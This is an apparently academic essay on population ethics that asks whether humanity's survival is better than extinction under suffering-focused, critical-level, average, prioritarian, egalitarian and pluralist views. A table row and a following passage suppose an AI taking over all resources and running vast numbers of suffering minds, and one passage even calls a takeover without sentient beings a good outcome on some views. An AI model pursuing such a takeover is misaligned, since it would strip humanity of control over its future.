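An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. People who hold the total view also want to avoid such futures, but s-risks affect the value of F more when suffering has extra weight.

Suffering on that scale could arise without malice, as suffering in factory farming does. It could be a by-product of sentient tools, simulated wildlife, or simulated violence that people might watch for fun without asking whether the characters are sentient.

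Cruelty could also lead to astronomical suffering. Knutsson cites the historian Edward Peters, who wrote that late twentieth-century torture methods cause far more intense pain than earlier ones. Better technology might make torture even more painful and let torturers keep victims alive indefinitely.

Conflict could also produce extreme suffering that neither side wants if extortion goes wrong. One side might threaten to create suffering minds and, to make the threat credible, arrange for this to happen automatically if its demands are refused. The other side might commit never to give in to threats. If each side makes its commitment before learning of the other's, the threat is carried out.

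The largest of these risks depend on space settlement. If only one life in a billion were dreadful in a settled galaxy, those lives would still far outnumber all the lives in an Earthbound future. A civilization that stayed on Earth could still create huge numbers of suffering digital minds, but it would have far fewer resources. Neither happens if humanity dies out and nothing replaces it, so averting extinction makes s-risks more probable even if it doesn't change how the survivors behave. If 1 percent of surviving futures contain astronomical suffering, raising S by one percentage point raises the probability of such suffering by 0.01 percentage points.

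### Who suffers if humanity is gone

Extinction prevents this suffering only if nobody else causes it. The table below uses Riché's estimate that other civilizations would eventually use 84 percent of the resources humanity would have used. That estimate depends on a disputed view about decisions. The other numbers are invented, and the table leaves out wild animals on Earth.

| Case | Suffering added if humans survive | Suffering added if they die out |
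|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces humanity | 10 | 0 |
| Successors cause as much per unit of resources | 10 | 8.4 |
| Successors cause 30 percent more per unit | 10 | 10.9 |
| Successors cause as much, but humans would also have relieved 4 units elsewhere | 6 | 8.4 |
| An AI takes all the resources and causes three times as much | 10 | 30 |

The fourth row represents the hope that a compassionate civilization would find suffering on other planets and relieve it. Tomasik doubts there is much to relieve, because most life elsewhere is probably bacterial. Knutsson lists the possibility of relieving such suffering among many considerations that point in different directions.

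The last row matters because, as Knutsson notes, AI is among the most feasible ways of killing everyone and the most likely to replace us with far more sentient beings. An AI that expands through space might run enormous numbers of sentient processes without regard for how they feel. Someone who cares only about suffering might therefore welcome extinction by asteroid but dread extinction by AI. If the AI created no sentient beings, though, that person would have to consider its takeover a very good outcome.

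Animals on Earth complicate matters further. The five critics assumed, cautiously in their view, that human activity has reduced the number of insects by a tenth, or about 14 million per person. If insects suffer and their lives are bad, people already prevent a great deal of suffering, though the size of the decline is very uncertain.

### Why proponents do not aim at extinction

Leading writers on suffering-focused ethics advise against trying to bring about extinction. In a short 2015 book, Magnus Vinding argued that negative utilitarians should not aim for it, and Knutsson cites his point that surviving humans may one day reduce wild animal suffering. Lukas Gloor has argued that averting extinction is unlikely to be a priority for people mainly concerned with preventing suffering, but that making advanced AI safe probably serves their aim, especially if its designers take precautions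 against the worst failures. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Tobias Baumann recommends extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, making politics less hostile, and preventing conflict between AI systems. Vinding, Gloor and Baumann all favour cooperating with people whose values differ from theirs.

Some reasons for this restraint follow from suffering-focused views combined with facts about the world. Extinction might result in more suffering than survival would. A failed attempt at extinction that killed most people could leave a more violent world. Anyone known to favour killing everybody would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and lose the chance to bargain with others. Knutsson adds a reason based on evidential decision theory. If similar agents elsewhere in a very large universe face similar choices, deciding to destroy what others value is evidence that those agents will do the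 same.

These reasons would all disappear in a sufficiently artificial case. Suppose Smart's ruler knows that the weapon will end all sentient life on Earth, that no life exists elsewhere, and that none will ever evolve. There would be no successors, bargaining partners, or similar agents, so negative utilitarianism would make using the weapon right. Some utilitarians reply that good people should follow ordinary moral rules, including the rule against killing, because doing so usually has the best results. Knutsson points out that this reply does not make the act itself wrong.

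Any other reason for restraint must come from outside negative utilitarianism. According to the website Socrethics, some philosophers add human rights to the view as a limit on how anyone may reduce suffering. Others hold back because they are unsure the view is true. Restraint is therefore well supported in practice, but a pure negative utilitarian cannot claim that it holds regardless of the facts.

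A reason not to raise extinction risk is not necessarily a reason to lower it. On a view that counts only suffering, lowering the risk without otherwise improving the future makes things worse if survivors would cause more suffering than would remain after extinction. People who hold this view could still support efforts to lower the risk that also reduce future suffering enough to outweigh this harm. They might also help to prevent extinction in exchange for others' help in preventing astronomical suffering, since both sides would rather humanity survive without extreme suffering than with it.

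The five critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz had similarly mixed views. Asked for the probability that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation, one said 85 percent, another 50 percent, and a third 55 percent assuming classical utilitarianism. A fourth gave 95 percent for extinction by AI and 75 percent for other causes. The critic who had argued that happiness cannot make up for the worst suffering gave 30 percent for pressing a button that lowers extinction risk and changes nothing else, but 75 percent for actual efforts combined. Most of the difference came from work on aligning AI with human values, which the critic expected to reduce s-risks as well.

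The same critic estimated a 52.5 percent chance that preventing asteroid strikes is bad while preventing an AI takeover is good, by multiplying the probabilities of the two judgements, 70 and 75 percent. This assumes that the judgements are independent, which is doubtful because both depend on how much suffering the future will contain. The group's numbers are weak evidence about the future. Most members had studied the subject for about a month, and they had agreed, before doing much research, to argue against the paper. But none of them thought actual efforts to reduce extinction risk were more likely to be bad than good.

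## Critical-level, average, prioritarian and egalitarian views

A large future can look worse than it does on the total view even if suffering gets no special weight. Critical-level theorists subtract a constant from the welfare of each life, and averagists average welfare instead of adding it up. Prioritarians give less weight to gains for people who are already well off, and egalitarians subtract value for inequality. Each change affects the comparison between survival and extinction differently.

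### Subtracting a constant from every life

*Critical-level utilitarianism* counts each life by how far its lifetime welfare, w, exceeds a fixed level c:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

If the critical level c is zero, the critical-level view is the same as the total view. If c is 10, a life at +50 adds 40, while a life at +6 subtracts 4 even though it is worth living. A life at +50 and a life at −50 cancel out on the total view, but with c at 10 they sum to −20.

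A positive critical level c is attractive mainly because it blocks the repugnant conclusion. It also favours long, unified lives. If c is 2, one life worth 10 adds 8, while two lives half as long and worth 5 each add only 6 in total.

On a critical-level view, a human future is good only if people's average welfare is above the critical level c. Suppose c is 10 and ten billion people live in each century, all with welfare of +8. Nobody is miserable, but each century reduces total value by 20 billion. Nobody knows how high c should be, and some philosophers think many people alive today have lives only barely worth living.

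Most animals are probably below any level high enough to block the repugnant conclusion, as Mogensen points out, even if their lives are good. The earlier invented example had 10 billion people at +50, 100 billion farmed animals at −2 and 10 trillion wild animals, compared with 14 trillion wild animals if people died out. If each wild life is worth +0.1, the totals in billions are:

| Critical level | F | B | F − B |
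|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total view) | 1,300 | 1,400 | −100 |
| 1 | −8,810 | −12,600 | +3,790 |
| 10 | −99,800 | −138,600 | +38,800 |

Any critical level above about 0.026, roughly one two-thousandth of a human life, makes survival better in this example. This is because people reduce the number of wild animals and, oddly, having fewer contented animals counts as an improvement at these levels. For the same reason, the possibility that people will one day save the biosphere from the Sun counts against survival.

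One could avoid this by giving simpler species a lower level. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed this because they see a positive level as a way of valuing a life's unity over time. An animal that lives only in the present has no such unity, so they suggest a level of zero for it. But suppose people have a level of 10, ants have a level of zero, and each ant's life is worth +0.001. Ten billion people at +90 add 80 each, or 800 billion in total, and anything over 800 trillion ants adds more, which brings back the repugnant conclusion with ants in place of barely happy people.

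A lower level for animals also makes an animal's life add more than a human life with the same welfare. If both had welfare of +20, the ant would add 20 and the person only 10. *Multi-species Population Ethics with Critical Levels* highlights the question of whether a human's existence is better than an animal's when their welfare is equal, and it is hard to believe that the human's is worse. *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism* (Williamson 2021) argues that neither a universal nor a species-relative level is acceptable, and rejects the theory. Someone who accepts that a world could be improved by losing most of its animals could still keep a universal level.

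Digital minds raise a similar difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulated human minds in which "spurs", copies that last for minutes or hours, do most of the work. A thousand spurs with lives worth +0.05 each add 50 on the total view. With a critical level of 10 they subtract 9,950, so a future that is very good on the total view can become very bad. But if the thousand spurs are episodes in one mind's life, that single life adds 40. Thornley argues in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that this dependence on what counts as one life is a reason to accept the total view instead. He adds that anyone who moves toward the total view should put more effort into humanity's long-term survival. That is right if human lives dominate the comparison, but in the table above, moving from a critical level of 1 to the total view makes survival worse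 than extinction.

A positive critical level has one more awkward implication. If c is 10, a million people at −100 have a total value of −110 million. Adding more than 110 million people at +9 would be worse, even though all their lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the *strong sadistic conclusion*. Any theory that adds up a single number for each life implies either this or the repugnant conclusion.

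### Averages and the background population

*Average utilitarianism* ranks outcomes by total welfare divided by the number of lives. *Variable-value views* multiply that average by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly and eventually levels off:

V = g(n) · (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)/n

With few people, a variable-value view behaves like the total view, because g is still rising steeply. With many, it behaves like average utilitarianism.

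On both, the value of adding a life depends on who else exists. The *background population* is everyone who will exist at a given level of welfare whatever we choose, including everyone who has already died. Suppose it contains Z lives with an average welfare of c, and we add X lives with an average of x. The overall average changes by

X(x − c)/(Z + X)

The numerator is the value critical-level utilitarianism would give if the critical level were the background average. When Z is much larger than X, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the numerator determines the ranking. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that average and variable-value views agree with critical-level utilitarianism once the background population is large enough.

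The background population is certainly large. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, but Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 10¹¹ were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year for 66 million years. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Most of these animals were small and died young, so their average welfare was probably close to zero, and slightly negative if suffering predominates in nature. Advanced alien civilizations could outnumber them all, and then the average could be almost anything.

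If the average is negative, adding lives that are not worth living can be an improvement. Suppose we add a thousand lives at −0.5 to a background population of a million at −1. The average rises from −1 to about −0.9995, although every added life is bad. On these views, human survival could be desirable even if the average life it led to were slightly not worth living.

Future wild animals would also not affect the comparison if they fared as past ones did, because adding lives at the background average does not change that average. In the earlier example, if past and future wild lives are both worth −0.1, the sign of F − B depends only on people and farmed animals. People contribute 10 × 50.1 and farmed animals 100 × −1.9, for a total of 311 billion in favour of survival.

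Average utilitarianism implies that adding bad lives can be an improvement, which most philosophers think is a serious defect. Parfit imagined a hell in which sadistic tyrants make nearly everyone's life much worse than nothing, and truthfully promise that any children will suffer slightly less than their parents. Having children would raise average wellbeing, so the view implies that it would make things better, even though the children's lives would be bad for them and their parents would suffer no less.

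Other people may not share this reaction. When Mogensen and colleagues asked non-philosophers about concrete populations, respondents tended to think it good to add people with terrible lives if this raised average welfare. When asked in general terms, they rated this slightly bad, with a mean of 3.31 on a scale where 1 is very bad and 4 is neutral. These answers might mean that averages matter to people, or just that people find it hard to judge a population without comparing averages.

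A background population with positive average welfare creates the opposite problem, because adding enough happy people below that average is worse than adding a few miserable ones. Tarsney and Thomas show that a large background population leads average views to versions of both the repugnant and the strong sadistic conclusions. Average views are attractive partly because they otherwise avoid these conclusions.

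### How much survival matters on an average view

Average utilitarianism might seem to make extinction a minor matter, because it gives no credit for numbers. Tarsney and Thomas test this with 10¹⁰ people alive now at +1, a possible future population of 10¹⁷ at +2, and a 50 percent risk of a catastrophe that would prevent that future. They ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk. Their results imply that everyone alive should accept a 2 percent loss of welfare in return for roughly these reductions:

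| View | Background population (average welfare 0) | Reduction in risk worth a 2 percent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 1 percentage point |
| Average | 10¹³ | 5 in a million |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion |
| Critical-level (c = 0) | Any | 1 in a billion |

On the average view, if there is no background population, reducing extinction risk is worthwhile only if future people would be better off than people are now. If there is a large background population, future people need only be better off than its average, which is much easier if that average comes from mice and fish. Counting past animals therefore makes the average view much more favourable to survival. But if future lives fell below the background average, past animals would count just as strongly against survival.

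The figure of 10¹³ is a rounded-down estimate of past mammals, with each weighted by its cortical neurons and lifespan to address the objection that a mouse should not count as much as a person. Even with this weighting, past mammals outnumber the people alive today by a thousand to one.

A defender of average views could instead count only lives in the future that our choices can still influence. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who both do this can produce an outcome that both think is worse than another they could have produced. Suppose Anna can create either one person at 0, who will be dead before Ben makes his choice, or one person at −1, who will live alongside the people Ben creates. Ben can then create either three people at +5 or one at +6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben ignores them and creates the one at +6, because an average of 6 is higher than 5. If she creates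 the person at −1, he creates the three at +5, because an average of 3.5 is higher than 2.5. Anna foresees an average of 3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so she creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at +5.

The restriction also removes less of the background population than it seems to. Most choices will hardly affect the number or welfare of the wild animals that live over the next century, at least 10¹² of which will be mammals.

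### Priority to the worse off

*Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. In its total form, it adds up a function of each person's welfare:

V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

The function f always increases, but more and more slowly, and f(0) is zero. One function with this shape, used here only for illustration, is f(w) = 50(1 − e^(−w/50)). With this function, a life at +50 counts as +31.6 and a life at −50 counts as −85.9, so the bad life subtracts about 2.7 times as much as the good one adds.

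Suppose 70 percent of future people have lives at +50 and 30 percent have lives at −50. For every hundred people, the total view gives +2,000 and this version of prioritarianism gives about −365. On this version, the future is bad if more than about 27 percent of lives are at −50, while on the total view more than half must be. The asymmetry is much stronger for extreme lives. A life at −200 counts for about −2,680, enough to cancel 85 lives at +50, compared with four on the total view. With this function, no life can count for more than +50, however good it is, so extremely good futures do much less to make up for terrible ones.

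The extra weight applies to whole lives, not to moments of suffering within them.

Prioritarianism does not avoid the repugnant conclusion. The function f hardly discounts barely good lives but heavily discounts excellent ones. In the example with 14 trillion wild animals, the total view favours extinction if a wild life is worth more than +0.075. With this f, the threshold falls to about +0.028. Prioritarianism therefore supports human survival less than the total view does if wild animals have slightly good lives. If their lives are slightly bad, survival is still better in the example, but by less than on the total view.

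### Counting inequalities

Many egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. If people continue to be born, there will be more such inequalities, so it would be best for equality if nobody else were born.

Whether a larger population is more unequal depends on how one measures inequality. One simple measure adds up the differences in welfare between every pair of people. Arrhenius (2013), in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, compares a population of two people, one at 10 and one at 20, with a population of 1,000, one at 10 and 999 at 20. The sum of differences rises from 10 to 9,990, although the larger population is almost perfectly equal.

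Egalitarians usually grant that greater welfare can outweigh inequality. But an egalitarian who adds up the differences in welfare between every pair of people, with any fixed weight, has to regard a large enough unequal future as worse than none, however good everyone's life is. This is because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, while welfare grows only in proportion to it. Suppose half of all people are at 40 and half at 60. With n people, total welfare is 50n and the sum of differences is 5n². Even if a unit of inequality counted for only a trillionth as much as a unit of welfare, the future would be bad overall with more than ten trillion people. Greaves and MacAskill's Earthbound estimate is ten times that. The philosopher Larry Temkin found a related problem, which he called the *repellant conclusion*. If inequalities simply add up, tiny gaps in a vast population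 are worse than extreme gaps in a smaller one.

Measures that divide by population size avoid this. The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes, adds up the differences between people and divides by average welfare and by the square of the population:

G = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all pairs)/(n² · average welfare)

The Gini coefficient falls from about 0.17 to 0.0005 when Arrhenius adds the 998 better-off people, so by this measure new people can improve equality. But Arrhenius thinks such measures are too lenient. Adding just one person at 20 to the original two also lowers the Gini, to about 0.13, even though the person at 10 is now worse off than two people instead of one.

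His alternative, *positive egalitarianism*, is the view that equal relations are good and unequal ones are bad. The original pair has one unequal relation, while the population of a thousand has 999 unequal relations and 498,501 equal ones. Suppose each unequal relation subtracts 1 and each equal one adds 0.5. Two people score −1 and three score −1.5, so adding people makes things worse at first. But six people score 0, and a thousand score about +248,000. A long future of people who are equal to one another could then be much better for equality than extinction.

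Positive egalitarianism implies that creating equally miserable people would be an improvement in one respect, an objection Arrhenius himself raises. *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism* presses this objection and adds that the view prefers a huge population with low, equal welfare to a smaller one in which everyone is equally and very well off. One could limit the value of equal relations at low or negative welfare, and in any case the view ranks populations only with respect to equality. If only exact equality counted, positive egalitarianism would also make little difference to any real future, because hardly any two people have exactly equal lives. Arrhenius suggests counting rough equality too, so that a pair at welfare levels 9 and 10 is good, a pair at 8 and 10 is neutral, and a pair at 5 and 10 is bad.

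Parfit avoided the argument differently, by denying that adding someone with a life worth living makes an outcome worse with respect to equality, even if that person is worse off than everyone else. Mogensen nonetheless thinks the argument's main assumptions are credible for anyone who values equality for its own sake. Including animals probably strengthens the argument. In the earlier example, each person is unequal to ten trillion wild animals but fewer than ten billion people, and extinction would end both kinds of inequality.

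A more moderate egalitarian view could take total welfare and subtract a penalty based on the average welfare gap between two people. Tarsney and Thomas show that, with a large background population, this view behaves like prioritarianism. If everyone in the background is at about zero and the penalty has a weight of one quarter, a new life at +50 adds 25 and a new life at −50 subtracts 75. Survival is then good for future people as long as fewer than a quarter of them have lives as bad as the others' lives are good. So an egalitarian can count every departure from the background as bad and still think that happy new people make the world better.

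## Pluralist views that value more than welfare

Critical-level, average, prioritarian and egalitarian theories combine people's welfare in different ways, but none of them counts anything else. Pluralists think other things matter too, such as scientific discovery, great art, or the existence of humanity itself. Counting these things strengthens the case for survival less reliably than one would expect, given that extinction would end most of them.

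### Achievement and decline

*Perfectionism* is the view that excellence in pursuits such as science, art, politics and sport is good in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happier. In Hurka's version, the good consists in developing the capacities central to human nature. Mogensen illustrates the difference between excellence and welfare with Achilles, who had to choose between a short, glorious life at Troy and a long, contented one at home.

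Pleasure has an opposite in pain, but on Hurka's version achievement has no opposite, because nobody can develop a capacity to a negative degree. Whether more history can still make things worse depends on how achievements at different times combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the past ten centuries scored 60 for achievement and that humanity could last another twenty centuries.

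| History | Sum | Average | Best century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends now | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Twenty more centuries at 30 | 1,200 | 40 | 60 |
| Nineteen more at 30 and one at 90 | 1,260 | 42 | 90 |

If achievements add up, survival is better whether or not a new peak lies ahead. If only the best century matters, survival is better when a new peak lies ahead and makes no difference otherwise. Parfit seems to have reasoned this way in *Reasons and Persons*, where he wrote that the highest achievements matter most and would come in future centuries. If the average matters, extinction now would be better, even if a new peak lies ahead.

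Hurka thinks averaging, or something close to it, suits achievement much better than welfare. Handfield's *A good exit* quotes Hurka's example of Muhammad Ali, whose career many people think would have been better without his last fights against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick, although many other boxers would have counted those performances as a career high. Similarly, humanity might do better to stop at its height than to continue for millennia in comfortable mediocrity. Hurka also gives a reason to expect a decline. The first ascent of a mountain or proof of a theorem is worth the most, and each repetition is worth less, so unless the supply of possible achievements is very large, later centuries will have less left to achieve.

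The comparison with a career is the argument's weak point. Ali's last fights detract from one man's story, but it is doubtful that a species has a story in that sense. The philosopher James Lenman argues that unless we think history aims at some goal, the "childhood" of our species can only mean its early years. A mediocre composer in the year 3000 would not make Bach's career worse. Averaging over people instead of centuries might even favour survival, since most people who have ever lived had little chance to develop their talents, and people in a fairly ordinary future could do better.

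Hurka's version also has trouble with the distant future. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, humans evolve into the Eloi, who are small, idle and dim. If the good is the full development of one's nature, and the Eloi's nature no longer includes higher faculties, then nothing has gone wrong, which Mogensen finds hard to believe. Perfectionists who think great achievements are still ahead of us have good reason to want humanity to survive now. Handfield points out that this reason must eventually disappear, because there are physical limits to what any civilization can do.

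### Humanity as something worth keeping

Another reason to want survival is to preserve what is already valuable, rather than to produce more value. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. Someone who loves an old cathedral does not want it replaced by a slightly finer one. Cohen thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and not only for the amount of value it contains. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2022) distinguishes three ways of justifying this intuition and argues that the third, "object-affecting" conservatism, can solve problems that the other two face.

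Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, similarly argues that humanity has *final value*, or value for its own sake, because of its distinctive intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. On this view, the right response to something with final value includes wanting it to go on existing. This explains why most people care whether humanity continues but do not want to make the population as large as possible at any given time.

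Handfield tests whether it is good in itself for a species to last longer. He imagines one human history with a population the size of New York City's, living over a short period, and another with a population the size of Swindon's, living over a much longer one. Each life in the first has a counterpart in the second that is no better and no worse. He sees no reason to prefer the longer history. If he is right, that is a problem for Frick's view, since humanity exists for longer in the second history and nobody is worse off. But someone who already cares about the chain of generations may well prefer the longer history, and Handfield admits it is hard to argue about intrinsic value without begging the question.

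Conservatism also changes what counts as survival. Finneron-Burns notes that "humanity" in such discussions seems to mean something like a corporate body, independent of the people who make it up at any time. A conservative will want that body to stay recognizably like us, and so might see it as a loss if our descendants became radically alien, even if they flourished.

Frick hoped that final value could give defenders of the procreation asymmetry a reason to want survival, but greedy neutrality can cancel this value as easily as any other. Conservatism doesn't help much either if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. Cohen's bias protects only things that are valuable on the whole, and he excludes unjust social arrangements even if they are valuable in some respect. Mogensen argues that if humanity would cause or undergo so much suffering that the total view favours extinction,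 this is strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. This inference is stronger when the suffering is inflicted by humanity than when humanity undergoes it, because a people worn down by disease would have little welfare but be no less worthy of preservation.

### Whether humanity deserves it

Several philosophers think humanity is no longer worth valuing for its own sake because of what humans have done. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended, because the species that did this "has lost its worthy status". Mogensen takes him to mean that it is no longer fitting to value humanity as one might value the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico. Nozick's claim is only about humanity's final value, so it doesn't weaken the reasons to want survival that come from people's welfare. It also assumes that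 the whole species shares the guilt. But the victims were human too, and it is odd to conclude that their murder ended humanity's worth.

Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be morally desirable, because there is "too much torment wreaked upon too many animals" and this will almost certainly continue and probably increase. If he is counting suffering, he needs the whole comparison of F with B, including the suffering of the wild animals that would live in our place. If he is counting cruelty, he can leave those animals out, since a fox does no wrong to a rabbit. But he then has to claim that human wrongdoing makes a world worse apart from the pain it causes, and say how much worse. Either way, his argument depends on his forecast, which could turn out false if people stop farming animals in ways that torment them.

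A third objection comes from conservatism itself. *Environmental holists* hold that species and ecosystems have value beyond that of the individual animals and plants in them. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at rates at least as high as those behind the five great mass extinctions, and losses could reach a similar scale within as little as three centuries. Writers on AI risk warn that a far more intelligent machine might treat us as we treat the rest of the living world. Mogensen remarks that humans already pose this kind of threat to other species.

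The biologist Chris Thomas points out that diversity has risen again after every past fall. Mogensen gives the example of today's tropical rainforests, which arose because of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Such recoveries should comfort someone who values diversity in general, but not a conservative, who wanted to keep the particular species that died. Handfield objects that if maximum biodiversity were good in itself, it would be desirable to resurrect the dinosaurs, but this objection works only against those who value diversity in general. A conservative who values humanity for its own sake therefore has to weigh it against the many species it destroys, and Cohen's principle doesn't provide a way to set the weights.

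Justice may also favour extinction. According to the philosophers Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer, promoting justice can be thought of as reducing or preventing injustice. If so, a just act merely avoids something bad, and every additional century of human history makes things worse in respect of justice, though many people think justice would be one of the best things about a good future. As with inequality, the best way to avoid further injustice would be for nobody else to be born. Egalitarians readily allow welfare to outweigh inequality, but John Rawls held that an injustice is tolerable only when it is needed to avoid a greater one.

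If that were a ranking of whole histories, it would be an extremely strong argument for ending the human race. But Rawls was writing about how people should arrange their institutions, not about whether there should be people. Similarly, if nobody made promises, nobody would break any, yet hardly anyone thinks a world without promises is better for that reason. Extinction might also be an injustice itself, even if nobody caused it by killing. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that failing to secure humanity's future would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for it. Mogensen notes that philosophers have written almost nothing on how to add up justice and injustice across a whole world, so the argument from justice is much less developed than the one from equality.

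### Projects that need later generations

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler grounds the importance of humanity's survival in the lives of people who already exist. He asks us to imagine knowing that we will live normal lifespans, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He expects that many activities would then seem much less worthwhile. The clearest case is a cancer researcher whose cure is decades away, but he thinks the loss would spread much further, because we rely on other people to carry on what we value. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than we suppose, and our own survival matters less. In a lecture outlined in the University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), he traces this concern to a conservative disposition to sustain the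 things we value.

The value of our activities might depend on there being a future or only on our believing that there will be one, and the difference matters if extinction is sudden. An engineered virus that killed everyone without warning would leave no time for anyone's work to seem pointless. In that case, our activities would lose value only if a project's success can depend on what happens after its owner dies.

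Handfield accepts that it can, and asks who has reason to delay extinction as a result. In his model, the welfare of generation i when there are n generations in all is

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

where p stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and s for shared goods, which it receives because later generations carry on its projects. A generation with no successors loses the shared goods. This, Handfield thinks, is the most powerful reason to avoid extinction.

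But the stars will burn out eventually, so some generation has to be the last, and delaying extinction passes the loss to a different generation. In the formula, B includes this loss for people alive now and F includes it for some later generation, so from an impartial point of view the two may roughly cancel. The reason to delay is therefore mostly *partial*, like a parent's special reason to help their own child. This reason always favours continuing, because the later generation that bears the loss would not otherwise have existed to complain.

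Handfield thinks that partial and impartial reasons will almost certainly conflict one day if humanity lasts long enough. Suppose a generation near the end has private goods of 30 and could gain 15 in shared goods by having children, whose lives on a dying planet would be worth −25. Having them would raise the parents' goods from 30 to 45, but on the total view the value of the outcome would fall from 30 to 20. He thinks the parents may find it hard to see that they should stop having children. He does not think we face this choice now, since later generations might recover and flourish even after a nuclear war.

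Scheffler's claim that the strongest reasons are partial is hard to accept on the total view, where the good lives at stake could number 10¹⁴ or more and would far outweigh any loss to the last generations. The claim is more plausible if unborn people count for little. In that case, the loss he describes adds to the years of life that Lewis counted, though nobody has tried to estimate how much.

*Contractualism* takes a stricter line. It holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns argues in an abstract reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Extinction* (2023) that contractualists can object to the pain, death and psychological trauma that extinction would cause existing people, but not to the loss of civilization or of people who would have been born. The dismay Scheffler describes might count as trauma. But this is a theory of when it is wrong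 to cause or allow extinction, so someone could accept it and still think a world without civilization is worse.

### How much extra value there could be

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) objects to all views on which humanity's existence adds value beyond the welfare of future lives. His targets include Frick, Kaczmarek and Beard, and Scheffler's later claim that we have reason to extend the chain of generations regardless of our own attachments. Defenders of these views accept that welfare matters too, and agree that extinction would be better if everyone in the future would be miserable.

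Fanciullo imagines a future in which every life is barely worth living, which is better than extinction, and one in which every life is barely not worth living, which he assumes is worse. We can turn the first future into the second by making its lives slightly bad, one at a time. At some point, survival stops being better than extinction. If only welfare counts, this happens when the good and bad lives balance. If humanity has extra value, it should happen later, but nothing seems to determine exactly when.

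For example, suppose there will be a thousand people, each with a life worth +1 or −1. If humanity's existence is worth an extra 100, survival is better as long as more than 450 of the lives are good. If it is worth an extra 500, survival is better as long as more than 250 are good. Defenders might say that the extra value vanishes when total welfare is negative, but then it matters only when total welfare is exactly zero. Or they might say that for a range of cases, survival is neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good, as one might say of Bach's genius and Einstein's. But the range must end somewhere, and where it ends is just as arbitrary as the original threshold.

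This argument proves less than it seems to. Weighted views need a weight for suffering and critical-level views need a critical level, and nobody has a principled way of setting either. Even the total view needs a rule for how much pain cancels a given pleasure. Fanciullo grants that the right weight may exist without our knowing it, and that he has not shown these views to be false.

His argument does show that defenders should say whether and how the extra value grows. If it is a fixed amount, it hardly matters in a large future. An extra 100 is decisive in the example with a thousand people, but in a future with 10¹⁴ people, average welfare of one trillionth of a unit below zero would cancel it. If each additional century adds more, humanity's final value could matter at any scale, but then a long enough history could make up for a great deal of misery, a conclusion Frick and Scheffler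 want to avoid.

### What people say when asked

Much of this debate relies on what seems plausible to philosophers. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers changed Parfit's 99 percent to 80 to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

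Some participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, participants were told that survivors would go on to have a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

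| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The US result for sterilization fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to neglect the long-term future, but also that people care how good that future would be. In a separate sample, participants who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse.

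The reminder's effect is the most informative result, because someone who has considered the future and decided that unborn people don't matter should not change their answer when told that extinction would prevent future people from existing. Many more people gave Parfit's answer after reading one short paragraph, which suggests that many in the basic version had overlooked the future, although some may have been following a hint about what the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and three in five of the Americans thought the first 80 percent of deaths made the greater difference.

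The utopia result is harder to interpret because that version also told participants that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, which the basic version did not mention. Some of the shift may therefore reflect concern for achievement rather than future happiness. None of the versions described a miserable future, so the experiment cannot show whether people think humanity should survive one.

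More recent surveys give some support to the pluralist reading. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent of participants thought extinction within about a century would be bad, 7 to 9 percent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of those who died.

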